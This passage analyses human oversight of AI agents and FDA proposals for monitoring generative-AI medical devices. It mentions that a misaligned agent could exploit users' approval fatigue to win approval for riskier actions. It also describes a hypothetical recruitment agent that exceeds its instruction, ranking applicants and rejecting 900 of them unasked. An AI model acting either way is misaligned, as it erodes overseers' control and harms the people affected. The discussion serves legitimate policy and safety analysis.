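Users also let the agent work for longer. Anthropic measured "turns", the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, autonomy can keep rising for some time without an update that a regulator could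 review.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from customers of a company that analyses software teams' productivity. It attributes longer runs to new models, but its figures support this only weakly. The longest runs with Opus 4.7 exceeded 150 minutes soon after its release, then settled near 90. The longest runs with the previous model had lasted between 70 and 100 minutes.

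Jellyfish Research also found that people were active for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. This difference follows partly from how a turn is defined, so it doesn't by itself show a collapse in supervision. A turn lasts until the user next does something, so a long turn is one in which the user did little. Some of the long turns were also mostly waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish.

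Outside Claude Code, Anthropic studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models, using Claude to judge from context whether a person was involved. Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. So people were less involved in the work that was hardest to check, such as searching for unknown security flaws.

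### Do experienced users supervise better?

Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions but interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

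If this reading is right, moving the human from in the loop to on the loop could improve supervision. A developer who has used the agent for months knows that it handles page layouts well and makes mistakes with dates. Watching for date errors may catch more mistakes than approving 200 edits one by one. Data from the company's own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

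The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, gives a less favourable account, in which experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even they let 91% of turns run without interruption. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares are the same for all users, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rise with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

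The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The study of experience covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Many of these users were probably professional programmers, who may have supervised this way from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could also explain the extra interruptions. Because it reports approvals and interruptions separately, the figures don't show whether people interrupted the sessions they had put on automatic approval.

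The study shows that experienced users still supervise the agent, but not whether they catch more of its errors. Software is also a favourable case for oversight, because a developer can run the code, test it and usually undo a bad change. A lawyer who lets an agent send letters has fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules based on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells agents and would benefit from such rules, but its argument is persuasive, and the EU's AI Act already accepts human-on-the-loop oversight for most high-risk systems. Such rules would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector can see from a log whether the developer approved an action,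 but would find it much harder to establish whether the developer was in a position to stop one at a given moment.

### Why approving every action stops working

The case against approving everything gets stronger as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with answers that METR can check, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

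Suppose the careers-site agent takes 20 actions for each hour of work that it saves the developer, and the developer needs 30 seconds to review each action. Suppose also that 1% of the actions are harmful and the developer catches 80% of those. These numbers are invented, but they show how the burden grows:

| | One-hour task | 27-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to approve | 20 | 540 |
| Review time | 10 minutes | 4.5 hours |
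| Chance that at least one harmful action gets through | 4% | 66% |

The last row comes from this formula:

$$1 - (1 - hm)^n$$

Here *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* is the share of harmful actions that the developer misses, and *n* is the number of actions. The developer is equally careful in both columns, so the risk rises only because there are more chances to miss a harmful action.

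Reviewing the agent's actions can take longer than the work itself. If the agent needs three hours for the longer task, the developer's 4.5 hours of review bring the total to 7.5 hours, and the agent spends most of that time waiting. That is still far less than the 27 hours the developer would need alone, so approving every action can be worthwhile. But the developer could save another 4.5 hours of dull work with one click on "approve automatically". If horizons doubled three more times, in about eleven months, the same assumptions would give 4,320 actions and 36 hours of review.

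Tasks at work are often less clear-cut than METR's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that models do worse when success depends on judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year earlier. OpenAI has also reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. An agent that can do 27 hours of well-defined programming may therefore manage much less of a vague assignment. That is a reason to check its work more closely, which makes the shortage of review time worse.

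Reviewing only the finished work doesn't solve the problem either. In Jellyfish Research's data, long turns with little supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about three working days to review it.

### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumed the developer would review the 540th action as carefully as the first. People who approve one request after another often stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If the developer caught 40% of harmful actions throughout the longer task instead of 80%, the chance of missing at least one would rise from 66% to 96%.

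Unlike a safety inspector, the developer also has a job to finish, and every request for approval delays it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people using agents must oversee them while pursuing their own goals. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

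*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. This figure helps explain why attention fades, because a person who says yes about 13 times for every no soon learns that yes is almost always right. Like a doctor's acceptance rate, though, it doesn't show how carefully people check.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this inattention to gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions. They leave open how to detect this.

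### Asking only about what matters

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 27-hour task would include about four irreversible actions. The developer could spend ten minutes reviewing each one, instead of 30 seconds, and finish the reviews in 40 minutes. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions is roughly the level 4 arrangement.

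It depends on picking the right four actions. An action can be easy to reverse and still do harm, as when the agent adds a line of code that exposes applicants' addresses and nobody notices for a month. In practice, another model increasingly does the picking.

The coding-tool company Cursor has an automatic review mode of this kind. Many commands run unchecked because they are on a permitted list or confined to a sandbox, an enclosed space where they can do little damage. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checks the commands that need more judgement and blocks about 4% of them. The agent then receives an explanation and can try something safer, so the user often never learns of the block. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

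In the other 93%, the review is one model checking another. A company could truthfully tell its customers that "risky actions are reviewed", and many would assume that a person reviews them. Adjusting the classifier is also a new way to change the human role. Cursor describes adjusting its classifier until it behaved more consistently. If an adjustment halved the number of blocks, users would probably see fewer requests, even though the main model and their own settings had stayed the same.

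Replacing the main model could have a similar effect, because agents also stop on their own to consult the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A new model that asked half as many questions would take the user out of many decisions, even if every permission stayed the same. To find out whether an update has changed the human role, a vendor should therefore count the agent's questions before and after it.

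Automated checks may also become less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

### When nobody chose the new purpose

The careers-site agent could also change its legal category without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose in the sixth week the developer asks it to "clear the backlog of unanswered applications", intending it to send everyone a polite acknowledgement. Instead, the agent reads the applications, scores them against the job advertisements, invites the 60 highest-scoring applicants to interview and rejects the other 900.

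Evaluating job applicants is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, but Article 25 applies to a company that changed the system's purpose or substantially modified it. It is hard to say who did either here. The vendor sold an agent for writing software, and the retailer asked for help with a backlog. The agent ranked people without being asked to, but it cannot have legal duties.

A regulator could argue that the retailer gave the agent a new purpose by combining a broad instruction with access to the applications. The retailer chose both and could have foreseen trouble. But under that reading, a company might become the provider of a high-risk system by writing one careless instruction, and find out only afterwards that it should have done a conformity assessment. The regulator could instead hold the vendor responsible, particularly if its advertisements promised that the agent could run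 any office process. A vendor that had advertised the agent only for programming would have a good defence.

If neither argument succeeded, nobody would have had to assess the agent for hiring or design human oversight for it. The careers-site case goes further than the general-purpose assistant that CERRE discusses, where HR staff typed the requests to compare candidates. Here, only the agent's log records the new purpose.

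Article 22 of the GDPR would probably deal with the rejections better, because nobody at the retailer read the 900 applications before the agent turned them down. The applicants could demand that a person review the decision. But they would first have to suspect that no person had read their applications, and a rejection email gives them little reason to.

The retailer could have prevented all this more easily in the third week by giving the agent a copy of the database filled with invented applicants, and no permission to send email. The agent could still have reproduced faults on the website, because it only needed a database that looked like the real one.

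## Can a system be reclassified while it is in use?

The careers-site agent became a recruitment system during a single task, and nobody was responsible for noticing. Reclassifying a system in use requires someone to measure what it now does, a rule for deciding which results matter, and someone with the power to reduce the system's autonomy. In August 2026 the FDA published ideas about how to do the measurement for medical devices that use generative AI.

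The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874, is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It proposes no policy change and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

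The ideas would affect few products today. MedTech Dive knew of none on the market, but Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI devices through FDA review, mentions one narrow product in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA cleared that product, UpDoc, in December 2025. It adds a language-model conversation to a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision.

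### Two axes instead of one label

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event;
- information that directs action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care;
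- action under a health professional's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The consequence axis runs from limited to severe harm. Three of the FDA's examples show why it needs both:

| Function | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin | Information that directs action | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower |
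| Starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke | Autonomous action | High |

A human is in the loop for the insulin advice, because the patient decides whether to follow it, but nobody is in the loop for the strep prescription. Under a classification based only on human involvement, the insulin advice would count as safer, although a wrong dose of insulin can kill.

The antibiotic tool would rank fairly high from the start, because its advice directs action and a mistake in treating sepsis can be fatal. If the hospital let it place orders while a doctor watched, it would move one position along the activity axis, even if its model stayed the same.

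It is less clear what would happen if the doctor stopped watching. The FDA means to judge by substance. According to Innolitics, it holds that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. By the same reasoning, approving everything unread should not count as supervision, but the FDA could apply that standard only if it knew how doctors behaved. It would help to test the person and the AI as a team instead of the AI alone, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes the FDA has suggested it might do for some devices.

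A conversational device can also change position while someone is using it. A patient might begin by asking what a drug is for, and six messages later the software might tell her to halve the dose. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess such devices over realistic conversations and not just single answers. A maker could declare one position in advance only by choosing the most directive one the device might reach.

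For now, a move on the grid has no legal effect. Covington finds it unclear how the grid relates to the FDA's three device classes, and the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect in each region. US law lets the agency move a whole type of device to another class by a formal order, after public comment, but that procedure is too slow for a single product that changes every month.

### Testing again after sale

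The FDA would assess these devices before sale roughly as medicine assesses doctors. A maker would first run benchmark tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across different patients. It would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a working clinic with its outputs hidden from the staff. The maker would test the finished device, with its instructions, safeguards and screen, because testing the foundation model alone would reveal little about how the product behaves. Innolitics reports that tests of AI agents would include checking whether the agent stops for a person before an irreversible action.

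Those results would become the baseline for monitoring after sale. Wilson Sonsini describes three methods:

- Repeating the benchmark tests: the maker tests the device again on a fixed schedule, and also after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model.
- Clinicians' review of samples: independent clinicians grade a sample of real inputs and outputs against criteria set in advance.
- Drift monitoring: the maker watches for a decline caused by changes in the patients, the data or parts of the model, and sets the thresholds in advance.

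Repeated benchmark tests check updates to the device, while the clinicians would review its outputs in bulk. Neither measures whether the doctor who normally uses the device catches its mistakes, so a maker would also have to test the doctor and device together.

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. Innolitics has proposed using a language model as the judge, with engineers and radiologists auditing its grades and a second model checking the first. This could greatly reduce the demand on specialists' scarce time. But if the device and its supervisor ran on the same foundation model, they might miss the same errors, and a single update could change both at once.

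That update might come from the developer of a foundation model rather than the device maker. The developer can change the model for every customer at once, and the FDA asks how device makers should detect this. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for changes in general, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release, with a PCCP (a pre-approved plan of changes) as one possible mechanism.

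Innolitics suggests running the same test every night. The maker can then detect a change in the model by comparing tonight's answers with last night's, without knowing which are correct. Suppose the antibiotic tool usually changes its advice on about 10 of 500 stored cases from one night to the next, because generative models vary. If it changes its advice on 70 one night, the model itself has probably changed. Specialists would still have to judge whether the new advice is better or worse.

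The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which model developers would give it confidential information about their models, possibly including a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer that sells mostly to programmers and offices may see little reason to take part. A contract that lets a device maker stay on one version of the model would protect it better.

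The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, argues strongly that it should. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics and its clients would benefit from the change, since makers could postpone much of the expense until they had revenue. Still, the argument is good for devices that change, because each update makes a study of the first version less relevant.

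### What the comments asked for

Businesses, doctors and patients had sent the FDA comments by the 19 October deadline. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 in total, with much conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) represents device makers and foundation-model developers, among others. The Chamber supports using the two axes to guide risk management and the choice of evidence, but it does not want a device's position on the grid to become a new legal category in practice, or to determine by itself which type of review the device needs.

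The Chamber also wants objective criteria for placing a device on each axis, with worked examples, because two makers might otherwise describe similar products differently. It warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk.

It also wants the consequence axis to reflect the "actual pathway from output to clinical action", including whether a qualified person reviews the output. Taken literally, this would make a device's rating depend on what happens in the hospital. A maker could get a lower rating because doctors check the advice, but would have to accept a higher one if they stopped checking, which the group's members might not welcome.

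Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. They are right about the model, but a maker cannot find out by itself how many errors the doctors on a particular ward fail to catch, so hospitals would have to help with some of the measuring.

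In September 2025 the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists triggers for reassessment among the topics. MedTech Dive counted more than 100 responses. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups thought manufacturers should do that reporting, and device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

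### How much can monitoring detect?

Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards makes sense only if monitoring can find a problem in time. Suppose hospitals use the patient monitor on ordinary wards, where 2% of patients have a real episode of instability. The original version catches 90% of these episodes, and the maker wants to know if a later one catches only 85%. The number of real episodes it needs is roughly:

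$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

Here *p*₀ is the original sensitivity and *p*₁ is the lower one. In a two-sided test, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The required sample is 316 episodes. Since only one patient in 50 has an episode, the maker needs data on about 15,800 patients.

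For a group of hospitals that uses the monitor on 1,500 patients a week, the waiting times would be:

| Fall in sensitivity | Real episodes needed | Patients needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 4,300 | 3 |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 15,800 | 11 |
| 90% to 88% | about 1,850 | about 92,500 | 62 |

The last row is the non-inferiority margin from the earlier example. A maker can enforce that margin before release by testing on several thousand stored episodes, but these hospitals would need more than a year to detect a breach once the system is in use.

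Frequent updates make the problem much worse. If the maker released a new version every week, each version would process only 30 real episodes before it was replaced. A version that detected 27 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, give or take about 11 points. After 11 weeks the maker would have its 316 episodes, but they would be spread over 11 versions.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows about every real episode, including those the monitor missed. Staff notice false alarms, but to find missed episodes someone has to review the records of patients who had no alarm. Even then, if a patient was treated early, the records may not show whether an episode would have occurred without treatment.

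### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

The maker can save time with a sequential test, which lets it look at the evidence after every episode instead of waiting for a fixed total. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. For the monitor, it would work like this:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Add 0.405 for every episode the monitor misses, and subtract 0.057 for every one it catches.
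3. If the total reaches 3.47, conclude that sensitivity has fallen.
4. If the total drops to −1.58, conclude that it has not, and start again from zero.

Each score measures how much better a result fits a sensitivity of 85% than one of 90%. A miss scores 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5, because the monitor misses 15 episodes in 100 at 85% sensitivity and 10 in 100 at 90%. The two limits give about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each round and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 85%. The false-alarm risk is 2.5% rather than 5% because the test checks for a change in only one direction.

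If sensitivity has fallen to 85%, the test needs about 200 episodes on average to reach a conclusion, compared with 316 for the fixed test. A larger drop takes fewer episodes to detect. If a faulty update cut sensitivity to 70%, the total would reach the upper limit after about 45 episodes, which these hospitals would see in a week and a half.

Repeated rounds bring more false alarms. With a healthy monitor, a round would last about four and a half weeks, so a year would have 11 or 12 rounds and roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. The maker can raise the upper limit to prevent some of these, but would then notice real problems later.

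A sequential test cannot supply the missing outcomes or keep up with weekly updates. The maker could keep one running total across versions, which would show that the monitor had got worse but not which update caused the decline. Small groups of patients remain hard to protect. If children accounted for 5% of real episodes, the hospitals would need about two and a half years to collect 200 episodes in children.

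It makes more sense to use each method for what it can do. Tests on stored cases are fast enough to check every version before release. Monitoring in use is slower, but it can reveal problems caused by conditions missing from the stored cases, such as a new laboratory analyser. The maker could also keep a few hospitals on the previous version for a while. A change in the patients would then show up in both groups of hospitals, while a fault in the update would show up only in the group that received it. The maker could also update the monitor less often, such as every three months, which would give each version time to accumulate about 390 episodes.

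### Who could move a system up or down?

The FDA's ideas would produce measurements, but the agency has not said which results would change a device's category. Other proposals address that question more fully.

One proposal is to license AI systems as states license doctors. Innolitics reports that the FDA's competency approach draws on a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026, and on a 2025 article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. A licence could widen in stages, much as a junior doctor works under close supervision before treating patients alone. A tool that orders antibiotics might begin with a doctor approving every order. After enough good results, it could place routine orders while a pharmacist monitored it, and later it might place them unmonitored.

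Under such a scheme, hospitals and independent examiners would measure the tool's performance, and a licensing body would set the results needed for each stage. A stage could require many supervised cases. If the tool made no serious errors in 3,000 of them, the licensing body could be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors was below about 1 in 1,000. If it made one, it would need more cases to support the same conclusion.

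Demotion could also work at two speeds, as it does for doctors in the United States. A state board can suspend a doctor's licence, which usually takes time, while a hospital can restrict what the doctor does on its own wards. A hospital could likewise put the tool back under a doctor's approval the same day, and the licensing body could decide later whether other hospitals should do the same.

Unlike a doctor, who is much the same a year after passing an examination, the tool can change overnight in every hospital if the vendor replaces its foundation model. The 3,000 good cases would then be evidence only about the old model. A staged licence therefore needs a rule that returns a substantially changed tool to an earlier stage until it passes the tests again.

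A change to an AI agent or its surroundings can invalidate the autonomy certificates that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose. The agent would then lose its permission before it had harmed anyone, which is the main advantage over monitoring. A user or administrator could also choose a lower level of autonomy at any time, without asking the certifier.

A certificate would stay valid even if the people approving the agent's actions gradually stopped reading them. Weekly changes would also overwhelm the certifier unless it approved minor ones based on automated tests, and someone would then have to decide which changes were minor.

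A more modest idea is to give a system separate labels for real-time and systemic oversight, a distinction that Gaube and colleagues draw. For the antibiotic tool, the first label might read "a doctor approves every order" and the second "the vendor tests every release, and the hospital checks the doctors' catch rate every quarter". If nobody tested the releases, the second label would have to include that fact, so a buyer could no longer mistake the doctor's approval of orders for control over updates.

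The hospital would measure the first kind of oversight, the vendor and hospital would share responsibility for measuring the second, and a compliance officer could check both. If either check failed, the hospital would have to change the label. Changing the label wouldn't restrict the tool's use, so the officer would also need written authority to limit it.

The arrangements compare as follows, where "down" means to a category with less freedom:

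| Arrangement | Who measures | What changes the category | Who can move the system down |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's ideas | Mainly the maker, perhaps with clinicians and outside testers | Not decided; a model change or a missed threshold would prompt new tests | Not decided, apart from the FDA's existing powers, such as recalls |
| Staged licence | Hospitals and independent examiners | Results at each stage, or a substantial change to the tool | The licensing body everywhere; a hospital on its own wards |
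| Autonomy certificate | An outside certifier | A change to the agent or its surroundings | The certifier; a user or administrator can choose a lower level |
| Separate labels | The hospital and the vendor | A failed check on either kind of oversight | The hospital, if it gives someone the authority |

The labels are the easiest to adopt, because a hospital could start using them immediately without a new law. Certificates suit agents best, since people can give an agent new tools in an afternoon. A staged licence takes the most work for everyone, but it is the only one of the three that ties more freedom to a record of good results. It should require strong evidence to move a tool up a stage and much weaker evidence to move it down, because a few weeks of unnecessary approvals after a false alarm do much less harm than a few weeks of wrong antibiotics.

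Moving a system down also requires people who can take over. Suppose the tool has placed 200 orders a day by itself for two years. If a doctor needs three minutes to check each one, restoring approval takes ten hours of doctors' time a day, which the hospital may have given to other work. The doctors may also be out of practice. A hospital that lets a tool move up should therefore keep a plan and some staff for moving it down again.

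### Cost, legal certainty and patients' exposure

Monitoring costs money for as long as a device is in use. To check whether the antibiotic tool's error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, clinicians would have to review a sample of about 480 recommendations, with the same statistical limits as in the monitor example. At five minutes each, that is 40 hours of specialist work, so a tool with weekly updates would need one full-time specialist just to grade it. A small hospital that used the patient monitor on 100 patients a week would need three years to collect 316 episodes.

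Some of this cost is avoidable. Hospitals can pool their data, and the FDA suggests that makers could monitor riskier devices more and others less. A vendor that moved from weekly to quarterly releases would cut the specialist's grading by more than 90%. If the vendor insists on weekly releases, the extra risk justifies the extra cost, though hospitals will want the vendor to pay it.

Companies also object that they need to know which rules apply before they invest. A device whose category could change at any time would be hard to finance, insure or buy. The Chamber's warning about sharp lines also applies here, because a small change in a measurement could greatly change a maker's duties.

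A regulator can answer much of this by setting the thresholds in advance, as the FDA already does with the pass marks in a PCCP. It can also leave a gap between the thresholds for losing and regaining a status. For example, the patient monitor could lose its status if its sensitivity fell below 85% and regain it only above 88%, so that a device near the threshold would not change category every month. A company would then know the rule but not the result, as is already the case when it applies for authorisation. Present law is not especially certain either, as the long dispute over SCHUFA's credit scores showed.

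The objection about patients is harder to answer, because monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. If the patient monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, it would miss about 10 additional episodes during the 200 that the sequential test needs on average, and about 16 during the 316 that the fixed test needs. Some of the patients whose episodes were missed could die, and a better study before sale might have protected them.

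Supporters of the trade can reply that delay also harms patients, since a locked monitor may be getting worse while a better version waits for approval. A maker can limit patients' exposure by first running a new version with its outputs hidden, then releasing it to one hospital in ten. The FDA could also confine the trade to functions where a mistake does limited harm and staff would soon notice it. Going by the FDA's own examples, that would allow more uncertainty for functions involving antibiotics for strep throat than for those involving clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

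These replies work only if somebody can restrict the device quickly when the results are bad. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring between makers, clinicians, hospitals and others, and that the ideas may need new legislation. Until those questions are settled, the FDA would be giving up pre-sale evidence in exchange for a safeguard it may be unable to enforce. It could reduce that risk by authorising uncertain devices only if a doctor approves each output, and by requiring new evidence before the maker removes that requirement.
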